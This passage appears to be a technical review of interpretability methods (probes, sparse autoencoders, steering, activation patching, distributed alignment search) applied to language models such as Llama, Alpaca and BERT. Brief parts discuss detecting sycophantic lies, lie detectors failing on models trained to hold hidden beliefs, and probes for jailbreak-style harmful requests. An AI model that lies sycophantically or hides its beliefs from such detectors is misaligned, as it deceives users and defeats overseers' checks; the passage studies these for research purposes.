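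Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. When Hewitt and Liang cut the extra layer to ten units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and part-of-speech accuracy barely changed.

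The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word make random tags easier to memorise, so low selectivity can be partly due to the activations.

A control task also has to account for other cues the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state came. To control for this, the researchers shuffle the labels among states from the same position and train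 control probes on them. The real probes still score higher than the control probes, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

### Why a good probe does not show use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available in the activations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing her uncle's tips, which are reliably wrong. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he tells her, but he doesn't share them and will keep investing according to his own beliefs. A probe is likewise trained to match the labels, whatever the model does with the same activations.

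Researchers may also not know which property the probe has found. If all the training statements are plain, uncontroversial facts, a probe for "true and commonly believed" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" would do as well as a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think this problem is unusually hard to avoid with truth, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements tend to have other things in common.

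### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels for training. Its first half, the encoder, turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

*ĥ* = *z*₁***d***₁ + *z*₂***d***₂ + … + *z*ₖ***d***ₖ + ***b***

Each *z* is the strength of one feature on this input, each ***d*** is that feature's direction, and ***b*** is again a constant, but here it is a list of numbers. The directions together form the dictionary. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction *ĥ* and keeps the number of active features small. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a public dictionary of 128,000 features, about 32 for every activation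 in the layer.

The features come without names. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a standard way to label them automatically. A language model receives passages that activate a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and proposes a description of what the feature responds to. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly new passages will activate the feature. The label scores higher when these predictions are closer to the true ranking.

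A label summarises which passages activated a feature in some sample of text. It does not show what the feature does inside the model, and it may be wrong about kinds of text that were missing from the sample. Average scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that one could build a useless dictionary in which most features respond to particular pairs of words, and therefore get excellent labels, while a few uninterpretable features that are always active reconstruct the activations. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

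Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to break down than artificial ones, but this result makes it unwise to treat a feature's absence from a dictionary as evidence that the model lacks it.

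### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested how well truth probes work on new forms of sentence. They followed an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell, training probes on statements about several topics, such as animals and cities, and testing them on a topic left out of training. The probes were nonlinear, with several layers, and the model was LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on which of the model's layers they read.

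The researchers then negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and the probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. New probes trained on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies reached only 53% to 60% on the negated facts. The negated statements were out-of-distribution for the original probes but hardly for LLaMA, whose training data must have contained the word "not" very often.

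A probe for "true and contains no negation" would have classified every negated statement as false and scored about 50%, since about half of them were true. These probes scored below 50%, which suggests that they responded to whether the earth and the sun were paired in the usual way and were largely unaffected by the "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann had no more success with a method that needs no labels, published by Burns and colleagues in 2022. It trains a probe on pairs of statements, each containing a statement and its negation. The probe must give the two statements probabilities of being true that are far apart and add up to about 1, as they should if exactly one is true. The probes satisfied both conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. They had learned to detect negation, giving positive statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04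 at two of the three layers.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation in terms of two directions. One separates true statements from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but the sides swap when the statements are negated. A probe trained only on positive statements cannot tell these directions apart and will probably mix them. If each direction contributes +1 for a true positive statement and −1 for a false one, the contributions add up to +2 or −2 on positive statements but cancel out on negated ones. If the probe gives more weight to the direction that flips, it labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

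Poulis and colleagues found that how much each direction matters depends on the layer in the version of Llama 3.1 8B they studied. They trained a probe at every layer on positive statements about cities. By layer 8 the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 9%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had studied, the two directions accounted for equal shares, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more.

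Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models being probed. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in the older Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the largest model, an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success. They also read the 8B model at about the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so its two failures may reflect the choice of layer. That explanation is less likely for LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann read three of its last layers, where one would expect the general direction to be the stronger one if the model had it, so Bao and colleagues may well be right about that model.

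Changes other than negation also make truth probes less reliable. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on the statements alone no longer transferred well. Probes trained on simple facts also did worse when the model had to combine several facts, for example to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

### Failed transfer between kinds of lies

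A probe can fail to transfer even when a direction exists that would have worked on both kinds of input. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Probes trained on any one of the five worked on the others. But they were barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that the separate probes had missed an existing general direction.

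They could also predict which probes would transfer by comparing the directions of two probes. The comparison gave more weight to dimensions in which the test activations vary a lot, because differences in dimensions that hardly vary have little effect on the probes' outputs. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary similarity between directions.

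The joint probe could succeed without a shared representation of truth, because a weighted sum can combine several narrow directions, such as one for sycophancy and another for facts, as long as they don't interfere with each other. Ying and colleagues did find several independent directions that each worked across all the data. However, pushing the activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along narrow directions increased its confidence in correct answers. They suggest the model may encode the general direction without using it to produce truthful answers.

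The problem persists in larger models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that lie detectors work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie. But the detectors that read activations do much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Anthropic describes one hypothesis that such failures occur because the detectors were trained on examples that were not the model's own lies, and so learned the wrong features.

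### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar requests

Smith and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to do better than plain probes on unfamiliar data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up on accidental regularities than a plain probe, which uses thousands of activations. They tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B by trying to detect requests with a harmful purpose. The training data included some jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into complying, and the unfamiliar test data included different jailbreaks and requests from other sources.

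The plain linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar data, with an AUROC of about 0.999. No single feature could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. This was partly because the dictionary lost information. When a plain probe read the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, it scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

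The comparison slightly favoured the plain probe, because the team had used a sparse autoencoder to clean up the data. One of the autoencoder's best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the team discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. A plain probe would presumably have relied on this difference too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

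Smith and colleagues do not claim to know why the features transferred badly. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the dictionary missed or captured only roughly. Sam Marks, replying to the post, argued that even a dictionary that broke down the activations perfectly might not yield probes that transfer better, so the experiment did not test the dictionary. Another participant suggested that a feature might match one of the model's own categories, which overlaps with harmful intent 98% of the time. The feature would then detect harm poorly even though it accurately represented the model's category.

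Results elsewhere are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with linear probes at recognising whether a question can be answered. On familiar data, the best single features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. On one unfamiliar dataset a few features matched the probe, and on another both methods did badly.

### When the dictionary no longer fits

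Lim and colleagues give a geometrical account of why a dictionary gets worse on new inputs. Activations do not spread evenly through the space available to them but concentrate along relatively few directions, which span what the researchers call the active subspace. Imagine a cloud of points that all lie close to a tabletop. Two directions along the table are enough to describe where each point is, and a dictionary learned from these points will consist of such directions. If new inputs produce points close to a tilted tabletop, the old directions miss part of every position. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as

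Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π is the operation that moves a point to the nearest point in a subspace. Δ is zero when the two subspaces coincide.

The researchers tested two small, older language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, on financial filings, prompts designed to elicit false answers, and web text newer than the models' training data. They repaired a dictionary by changing only the features' directions, keeping each feature's strength on every input the same. They first rotated the whole dictionary onto the new active subspace, then refitted the individual directions.

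The clearest results come from GPT-2 Small on the prompts designed to elicit false answers. Lim and colleagues used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of part of a layer from its input. They measured how much the model's support for its answer dropped when they removed the 32 most important features. A bigger drop means that the features account for more of the model's behavior. The score was 0.74 with the original dictionary and 0.96 after the repair. But rotation alone reduced Δ from 7.63 to zero and lowered the score to 0.44, so a dictionary can span the right subspace and still assign the wrong direction to each feature.

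A label based on what activates a feature can therefore miss a change in how the feature affects the output. For a prompt that GPT-2 should continue with "American", the three main features in the original dictionary pushed the output, on balance, away from words for nationalities. After the repair, they pushed it towards those words, although they were exactly as active as before, so their labels would have stayed the same.

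In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794. Lim and colleagues describe the active subspace as the directions the model uses, but they identify it by where the activations are largest, and a large activation may have little effect on the output. Their evidence that the activations shift is therefore stronger than their evidence that the model computes its answers differently.

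### What a failed reading could mean

When a probe or feature stops working on new inputs, the network may lack the concept or not apply it to those inputs. It may also encode the concept differently there. Or the encoding may be unchanged, and the probe or feature may have learned something else that correlated with the concept in the training sample. Only the last possibility leaves the case for a single concept intact, since a network with one state for true affirmative statements and an unrelated state for true negated ones would fail the same-tracking condition.

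The simplest check is to ask the model to judge negated statements. If it does so correctly, the information must be present by the time it answers. If it gets them wrong, the concept is more likely to be absent, though a model can also fail for unrelated reasons.

The next step is to train a new probe at every layer on labelled examples of the new inputs, with control tasks. If no selective probe works at any layer, this is evidence only that the activations lack the information in a form such probes can detect. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that when features overlap, a linear probe can work on familiar combinations of them and fail on new ones, even though a non-linear method could still tell the features apart.

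If a new probe works, researchers can try it on the familiar inputs and try the old one at other layers. A direction that works on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, including kinds left out of its training, would suggest that the failure came from the old probe. That is the best explanation for the early-layer failures in Llama 3.1 8B, since probes from its middle layers handled negation without being trained on it. If the old and new directions are unrelated and each works only on its own kind of input, the model probably encodes the concept in two ways. Researchers can run a similar test on a dictionary by checking whether new directions for its existing features repair it or whether it needs new features.

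These checks require labelled examples of the new inputs, which researchers won't have when they don't know the answers. Even if a direction predicts the labels on both familiar and new inputs, the model might use it only on the familiar ones.

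## How do interventions test whether a representation is used?

To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations partway through a run, let the later layers finish the computation, and see what happens to the output. The methods differ mainly in what researchers put in place of the original activations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values 2 and 1 for some input, and a probe finds a property along the direction (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length 1, so the input's position along it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Erasure sets this position to 0 by changing the activations to 0.8 and −0.6. A probe that reads only this direction then gives the same result for every input. Steering adds the same amount to the position for every input, and an interchange intervention replaces the position with that of another input. None of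 the three changes the part of the activations at right angles to the direction.

### Erasing grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used erasure to study how BERT, an early language model from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects. BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the researchers hid the verb and counted BERT as correct if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". They chose this task because no system can do it reliably without information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the task didn't need this information, they would have learned nothing from finding that erasing it had no effect.

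They first trained a linear probe to tell singular nouns from plural ones in one layer's activations, and then removed the probe's direction:

*h*_new = *h* − (θ·*h* / ‖θ‖²) θ

Here *h* is the list of activations, θ is the list of probe weights, and θ·*h* is the weighted sum that the probe computes. Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so Lasri and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the noun's number. They removed between 17 and 70 directions out of 768, depending on the layer.

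Erasing the subject's grammatical number at any layer from 0 to 5 lowered accuracy by 27 to 32 percentage points. (Layer 0 is the representation of the word before BERT's layers add information from its context.) Removing as many random directions lowered accuracy by 6 points at layer 0 and had no measurable effect at the other layers.

From layer 9 on, erasing the noun's number did not lower accuracy, although a probe could still decode it there almost perfectly. BERT therefore contained information at that position that it did not use for this task. By then it had passed the information on to the verb. Erasing number at the hidden verb's position lowered accuracy by at most 4 points before layer 9, but by 23 to 33 points in layers 10 to 12. Much of the information apparently reached the verb through other words. When the researchers stopped the verb's position from getting information directly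 from the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10%, compared with up to 40% when they stopped every position from doing so.

BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from the noun, or the noun directions from the verb, did not hurt performance. This is probably a better control than removing random directions, since activations may hardly vary along a random direction. The result also suggests that BERT lacks the single linear representation of "plural", used for both nouns and verbs, that same-tracking would require.

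A drop in accuracy after erasure is good evidence that a network depends on something in the removed directions, but it tells us little about what that something is. Seventy directions can carry a good deal of information besides grammatical number. If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may still be using information about the property that remains in a form no linear probe can detect. It would be more convincing to change BERT's representation of a singular subject to a plural one and find that BERT then gave "go" a higher probability than "goes".

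### Steering

Steering comes closer to this, because researchers choose which way to push:

*h*_new = *h* + α*v*

The vector *v* is a direction that researchers associate with some property, and α is how strongly they push the model's activations in that direction. If the model refuses more requests as α increases, the direction gives researchers some control over refusal.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence doesn't establish that the model has an internal variable for refusal with *v* as its direction. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work just as well, and the push may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't use in its ordinary decisions. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal maximum raised the same difficulty. Conversely, a probe can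 be very accurate while steering along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues would be more confident that a direction corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation if steering along it worked on other kinds of input, affected little besides the intended property, and combined predictably with other interventions.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. They then run the network on the base again, but replace some of its activations with those from the source. Researchers usually call this an interchange intervention when they choose which activations to replace in order to test a hypothesis about what those activations represent.

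In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) illustrate patching with two film reviews that differ only in an adjective and a verb. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on both and measured how strongly it favoured "terrible" over "great" as the next word. Copying a layer's activations at every word from one review's run into the other's has exactly the same effect as changing the input, because the later layers receive nothing that depends on the original review. Copying the activations at a single word is more informative. At layer 2, copying those at either the adjective or the verb alone shifted the model's preference about half as far as copying the whole layer, so the information was still spread over both words.

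Patching is less arbitrary than steering because the network computed the new values itself for a real input. But copying all the values at one word also copies every difference between the two inputs at that word. If one review were both more negative and more formal than the other, patching would not show which difference mattered.

A successful patch also shows only that changing these activations is enough to change the answer. As Joshi and colleagues point out, researchers often call the activations "the mechanism", which implies that the model needs them and that no other pathway could produce the answer. To test whether the activations are needed, researchers have to disrupt them in a run that would otherwise give the right answer, though even this doesn't show whether other pathways exist.

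### The PriceTag task

Patching becomes a more exact test when researchers say in advance what each internal state stands for and what should happen when they replace it. They do this by writing a simple causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. If replacing a variable in this model always has the same effect on the answer as replacing the matching state in the network, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

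In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In the PriceTag task, Alpaca receives a price and two bounds, all between $0.00 and $9.99, and has to answer "yes" if the price lies between the bounds and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis was that Alpaca checks the price against each bound separately and answers "yes" only if the price passes both checks.

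Suppose the base asks whether 4 is between 2 and 6, and the source asks whether 4 is between 5 and 9. The researchers move only the result of the lower-bound test from the source to the base:

| Run | Lower-bound test | Upper-bound test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: is 4 between 2 and 6? | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Source: is 4 between 5 and 9? | Fail | Pass | No |
| Base with the source's lower-bound result | Fail | Pass | No |

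If some part of Alpaca's activations holds the result of the lower-bound test, copying that part from the source to the base should change the answer from "yes" to "no", even though the price in the base question is still within the bounds.

This swap alone would be weak evidence, because many other hypotheses predict the same result. The activations might hold the source's final answer, which is also "no". Or they might hold the source's bounds, 5 and 9, which would also lead to "no" because 4 isn't between them.

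In a better pair, the base question is whether 4 is between 5 and 9, and the source question is whether 9.50 is between 5 and 8. Both answers are "no", but the base fails the lower-bound test and the source fails the upper-bound test. Moving the source's lower-bound result to the base makes the base pass both tests, so the answer should become "yes". Copying the source's answer or its bounds would leave the answer at "no", since 4 isn't between 5 and 8 either. Researchers therefore need to test many pairs, including some for which rival hypotheses make different predictions.

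### Distributed alignment search

The researchers still have to find the part of the activations that holds the result of the lower-bound test. It may not be a single activation, or even a small group of them, because a network can spread a variable over many activations and use the same activations for other things. Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a set of directions instead. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the swap as

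*r*_new = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *r*_base + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *r*_source

Here *r*_base and *r*_source are the activations at the same place in the two runs. The rows of *Q* are the chosen directions, written as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying activations by *Q*ᵀ*Q* keeps only the part along these directions, and multiplying by *I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q* keeps the rest. The formula therefore combines the part of the source's activations along the chosen directions with the rest of the base's activations.

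Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, the base activations are (2, 1), and the source activations are (1, −2). The base's position along the direction is 2 and the source's is −1. The formula gives (0.2, −1.4), whose position along the direction is −1, the same as the source's. Its position at right angles to the direction is the same as the base's.

To learn *Q*, researchers use the simple causal model to compute the answer that should result from the swap for each of many pairs of base and source inputs. They then perform the swap in the network with the current *Q*. The loss is higher when the network gives that answer less probability. Gradient descent adjusts *Q* to reduce the loss, while the network's weights stay fixed. Unlike training a probe, training *Q* can reduce the loss only by changing what the later layers do.

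Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the simple causal model's answer after the corresponding swap. As with probes, the score means little without a baseline, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and the answers will match on those pairs even with a useless *Q*.

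### How well the hypotheses fitted Alpaca

Wu and colleagues used a version of the method that also learns how many directions each variable needs. They compared four hypotheses about how Alpaca does the task, all of which would solve it perfectly. In two of them, Alpaca tests the price against the bounds. In the third, it calculates the midpoint of the bounds and checks whether the price is close enough to it. In the fourth, it passes the pair of bounds to the output as a single item.

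| Hypothesis | What the swap moves | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound test | Result of that test | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both tests | Results of the two tests | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | The midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pair of bounds | The two bounds as one item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses fit much better, beating random directions by 36 to 40 percentage points, compared with only 10 to 12 for the other two. Alpaca's ordinary accuracy on the task was 85%, so the best scores are about as high as one could expect. Scores can exceed ordinary accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the network in a better state to answer. Each score is the highest from many positions and layers and from three training runs, so all of them, including those for the rival hypotheses, look somewhat better than a typical result.

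Wu and colleagues also tested the both-tests hypothesis on a thousand questions that Alpaca answered wrongly. The IIA was still 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca processes these questions by the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right answer. If so, Alpaca can represent and use the relevant variables and still answer wrongly.

A low IIA would not have shown that Alpaca lacked the variables, because the search covers only linear directions and researchers can test only the algorithms they have thought of. A high IIA can also hide exceptions. When Huang and colleagues studied the same task in a version of Llama 3 8B, they noticed that the model might take a shortcut, answering "no" without checking the upper bound when a price fails the lower-bound test. For those inputs there may be no upper-bound result to move, even though the two-test algorithm gives the right answer.

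### States that no input produces

Any intervention risks putting a network into a state it never enters by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Grant and colleagues (2026) found interventions that did this and activated hidden pathways. The network's behaviour after such an intervention would be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Interchange interventions reduce this risk because both parts of the new state come from ordinary runs, but there may be no input that would produce the two parts together. In the first PriceTag example, the patched activations may still represent a price of 4 and a lower bound of 2, along with the result that the price is below the bound, a combination that no real question would produce in Alpaca.

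The experiment still has value. Many combinations of variables in the simple causal model occur naturally, such as failing one test and passing the other. If the later layers depend only on the test result, and not on the price and bounds that produced it, the contradiction shouldn't matter. The objection is more serious when researchers push a state far outside its normal range or don't check whether the patched activations resemble ordinary ones.

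### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a more specific problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Swapping activations between two runs can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in both original runs.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for the base input and −1 for the source input, so it distinguishes them, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. Replacing either activation's base value with its source value therefore leaves the output unchanged.

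Now suppose a search has found the direction halfway between the two, (1/√2, 1/√2). The base activations are (1, 0) and the source activations are (−1, 0), so their positions along this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Replacing the base's position with the source's gives (0, −1). The second activation is now −1, and the output changes. The difference in the unused activation has switched on a pathway that neither input used. Someone who saw only that the swap worked would think they had found a variable the network relied on. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, giving equal weight to the unused and dormant parts maximises the illusion in simple cases like this.

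Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues contested the interpretation of one reported case in 2024. But the toy example suggests a simple check, copying the whole state. This changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) without changing the output, so copying part of the state has an effect that copying all of it does not.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that such excesses are common. On one benchmark, the typical effect of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of copying the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part moves the answer three times as far as the whole state does, the rest must move it in the opposite direction by about twice the whole state's effect. A learned part can therefore have a large effect without isolating a variable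 especially well.

They attribute most of the excess to how researchers usually train *Q*. The standard loss rewards any change that makes the desired answer more probable, even after the swap has a larger effect than copying the whole state would. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained *Q* to match the effect that the network itself produces. IIA can hide the problem because it depends only on which answer is most probable, not on how much the swap changed the output.

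Copying the whole state is a natural standard when the swap should produce the source's own answer, as in the tasks Tanyel and Ayvaz studied. It works less well for pairs like the second PriceTag example, where the swap should produce a "yes" that neither run gave. Those pairs already rule out some simple illusions, but not all, because a search might still find a direction that pushes the network towards "yes" when that is the correct answer.

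### Maps that do the work themselves

The third objection is that distributed alignment search uses a linear map between the network and the simple causal model, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, and a network may well encode some variables nonlinearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, almost any network that solves a task fits almost any algorithm for it. They mainly assume that each layer's activations still identify the input and that some setting of those activations would produce each possible answer. They also assume that the inputs can be listed, that the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps, and that it does the task correctly. A complicated enough map can then, in effect, look up which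 inputs the activations came from, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map would be performing the computation that researchers wanted to attribute to the network.

Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm finds the repeated name and then outputs the other one. With complex non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to this only in a fully trained model.

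One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but the evidence then depends on the assumption that networks encode information linearly, and there are signs that they encode some concepts non-linearly. Allowing only linear maps makes positive results more meaningful but misses some variables. The choice between simple and powerful probes is similar, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled that debate.

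Another reply is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The map may be extremely overfitted to the known inputs, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. The experiments with random weights weaken this reply, because their maps worked on held-out test examples. However, those examples were of the same kind as the training examples, so they tested generalisation only weakly.

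Wu and colleagues ran a more demanding check on their linear method by applying it to a LLaMA model with random weights. The IIA reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). They even found directions that made this model more likely to output "dog" and "give" than "yes" and "no". But when they changed the inputs or instructions, the IIA fell to 0%. The IIA for the alignments in Alpaca fell much less under such changes.

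So a high IIA is more convincing if the same kind of map scores much lower on an untrained network and still works when the inputs change. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps gradually became sufficient during training. Even if no absolute score can establish whether a network implements an algorithm, this trend is some evidence that training made the relevant variables easier to find.

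### Levels of causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about interpretability arise because researchers don't specify what kind of causal claim they are making. They use three levels of claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims about association concern which things occur together, claims about intervention concern what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

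Suppose researchers are studying why a model refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals, they can conclude that some activations are associated with refusal. If changing those activations makes refusals more common, they can conclude that the change increases refusals on the requests they tested. They are asking a counterfactual question if they want to know which internal change would have made the model refuse a particular request it complied with. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence at one of these levels does not justify a claim at a higher one. An answer for one request also may not apply to another.

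A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The study classified claims largely by their verbs, treating "encodes", for example, as potentially implying more than a successful patch can show. The paper acknowledges that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of mistaken findings.

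Researchers can run a network on exactly the same input with and without a change, and so observe what the change does to a single answer. Most experiments on people lack this advantage, since nobody can give the same patient a drug and a placebo at the same moment. But it is hard to know whether an intervention has changed only the variable in question. The claim "Alpaca would have answered 'no' if the price had failed its lower-bound test" is about a case where only the result of that test differs, and the swap may have altered other things as well.

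Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to say which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. A high IIA for the lower-bound test, for example, fits both an algorithm that represents only that test separately and one that represents both tests. These two explanations are compatible because the first is a less detailed description. In other cases, the explanations may predict the same results on every input tested so far but different results on other inputs.

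### Use on familiar inputs and use on new ones

When a swap passes these checks, it is much stronger evidence of use than a probe. In Alpaca, the later layers apparently use a particular part of the activations as the result of comparing a price with a bound. The same part has this effect for many prices and bounds, so it is not tied to one memorised question. This meets much of the requirement that the system use the information. It is also more specific evidence than erasure could provide, because the answers change in the way the supposed content predicts.

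This may not amount to using a concept. A variable that records whether a price exceeds a bound could be part of a general ability to compare quantities, or of a mechanism that works only for questions of this form. Swaps within the PriceTag task cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the task does not include comparisons of other quantities, such as heights or dates.

Wu and colleagues also tested only brackets between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. A question about a one-dollar bracket would therefore be new relative to the inputs on which they identified the mechanism, even if Alpaca's training data contained many like it. Huang and colleagues define out-of-distribution inputs this way, partly because researchers often can't access a model's training data.

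On such an input, Alpaca might answer correctly without computing the result of the lower-bound test, for instance by recognising a familiar pair of numbers. It might also compute the result but encode it along other directions. A swap using the old *Q* would then change the wrong directions and fail, even though the network was still using the result. Or Alpaca might compute the result as before while another pathway determined the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to perform swaps that involve the new inputs.

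Even if a model uses the same state, it may still answer incorrectly. Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers had a high IIA but poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They think the model can probably compute these states easily whether or not it gets the answer right.

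## Do networks trained on games and arithmetic apply rules or many local shortcuts?

The PriceTag experiments looked for one comparison inside a large model that can do many other things. Networks trained only on arithmetic or a board game are easier to analyze. Researchers also know the correct rule for these tasks, so they can compare it with what the network computes.

### Grokking

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 57 comes after 56.

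The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by placing them around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adding their angles. Modulo 12, for example, each step of 1 covers 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

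The network's activations hold the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two standard identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

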